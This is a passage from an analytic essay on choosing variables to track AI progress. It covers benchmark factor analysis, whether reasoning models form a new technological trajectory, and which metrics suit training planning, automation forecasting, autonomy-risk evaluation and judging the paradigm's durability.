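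*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reduced this problem by analyzing four benchmarks separately in each period. The first component explained 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. A second component seemed to separate searching deeply for an answer from recalling a wide range of facts. But the later group contained only four models, too few to establish the change.

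A component can also matter far more than its share of the variation suggests. The second and third components in Ruan and colleagues' data together explained only about 17 percent of the variation, but programming ability drove performance as an agent. A company that wants a coding agent would lose the most relevant information by keeping only the average.

Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for why one component is so large. Models may have a single underlying ability that makes them better at everything as it improves, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but under the second explanation, a single number would no longer summarize them well if developers changed their priorities. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern weak evidence for the second explanation, since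 Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced math.

None of these analyses includes cost. If one factor explained every benchmark perfectly, the success rate and task length in the invented example might be combined into one axis, but price would still need a second. A single capability number is reasonable for comparing the best models over several years, but only if cost doesn't matter.

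### The same trajectory or a new one?

Since 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason at length before they answer. Whether this continued the trajectory of pretraining or began a new one depends partly on which variable one uses. In Cimoli and Dosi's account, a break in the old regularities would suggest a radical change in the underlying knowledge.

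Cross-entropy loss suggests a break in the trajectory. A lower loss used to generally mean a better model, but the gains from reinforcement learning hardly show up in the loss. Engineers working on reinforcement learning also need different knowledge, such as how to write problems with checkable answers. There is also a new trade-off between accuracy and tokens, because the same finished model can now be more accurate if it writes more. Epoch AI's forecasting test fits this reading, since separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted the index best.

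Time horizon suggests continuity. It has kept doubling since GPT-2, and the doubling sped up when reasoning models arrived, without a gap or reversal in the trend. Users still want finished tasks. Cimoli and Dosi describe learning within a paradigm as local and cumulative, meaning that engineers look for new techniques close to the ones they already use and build on past experience. Reinforcement learning fits that description because developers apply it to pretrained networks and had used it in post-training before reasoning models existed. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, a lower pretraining loss still led to a better final model.

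Each argument has a weakness. A service can improve steadily while the technology behind it changes completely, as lighting did when bulbs replaced candles, so a steadily growing time horizon doesn't rule out a new trajectory. The jet engine example shows that measuring a single technical characteristic can make a break look bigger than it is.

One of the three jumps in jet engines came from high-bypass engines, which send most of the air around the engine's core instead of through it. These were still jet engines, but they raised the combined score from about 0.5 to 0.7 and made possible a long series of further improvements. Bonaccorsi and colleagues call this a new trajectory. Reasoning models look similar, because the basic product is still a large pretrained network but developers have found a new direction for improving it. This would make them a new trajectory within the same paradigm.

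A surface covering the years before and after reasoning models arrived would be better evidence. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) traces accuracy against the compute used to answer, but it studies reasoning models, so it can't show how the trade-off changed when they arrived.

### Choosing variables for a purpose

| Purpose | Main variables | What to report with them |
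|---|---|---|
| Planning a training run | loss on a fixed text, then pass rates | training compute and the cost of running the model |
| Forecasting automation | success rate and cost per success on real jobs, by task length | who checks the work and how long it takes |
| Judging autonomy risk | success on complete projects and on their separate steps | software, budget and number of attempts |
| Judging whether the paradigm will last | movement of the trade-off surface at a fixed budget | characteristics on which rival designs do better |

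Loss is a suitable variable for planning a training run because engineers can extrapolate it from small models. Ruan and colleagues concede that their cheaper method, which tests existing models, can't replace training models of several sizes when a developer is choosing pretraining settings. It is more useful for predicting the effect of techniques applied after pretraining, where 10 to 20 models may be enough. If a large part of the compute will go to reinforcement learning, the developer also needs pass rates.

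For forecasting automation, METR's time horizon gives a rate of growth, but records of delegated work are a better guide to the current level. If the 33-fold gap Naam calculated between the two for OpenAI stayed constant, and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach any given horizon on delegated work about a year and a half after reaching it on METR's tasks. Employers will also compare the cost per success with a person's wage, so a forecast based on horizons alone could be too early for jobs where checking is expensive.

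Autonomy risk is the risk that an AI could carry out a long and harmful project without human help. Cost and reliability matter less for this risk than they do to an employer, because someone with a large budget may be able to try repeatedly. An agent that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. An 80 percent time horizon would therefore understate the danger, unless a failed attempt is likely to alert someone who can stop the next one. Testers should use the best available software and a generous budget, and should track performance on individual steps as well as on complete attempts.

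Reporting several variables together can help readers judge whether the paradigm will last. If performance at a fixed budget stops improving and only higher spending brings better results, the paradigm may be running out of improvements. A rival might also first show its advantage on a characteristic that few people plot, as small disk drives did. Lim and Anderson reviewed 40 studies that mapped trajectories to look for disruptive technologies. Most used a single performance measure, although past disruptions have often come on a measure that nobody had considered. In the 2025 benchmark of teaching knowledge, one of the cheapest models on the frontier was LFM 7B, which does not use the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Its score of 62 percent would not have put it on a chart of the best scores, but it cost only one cent per million tokens.
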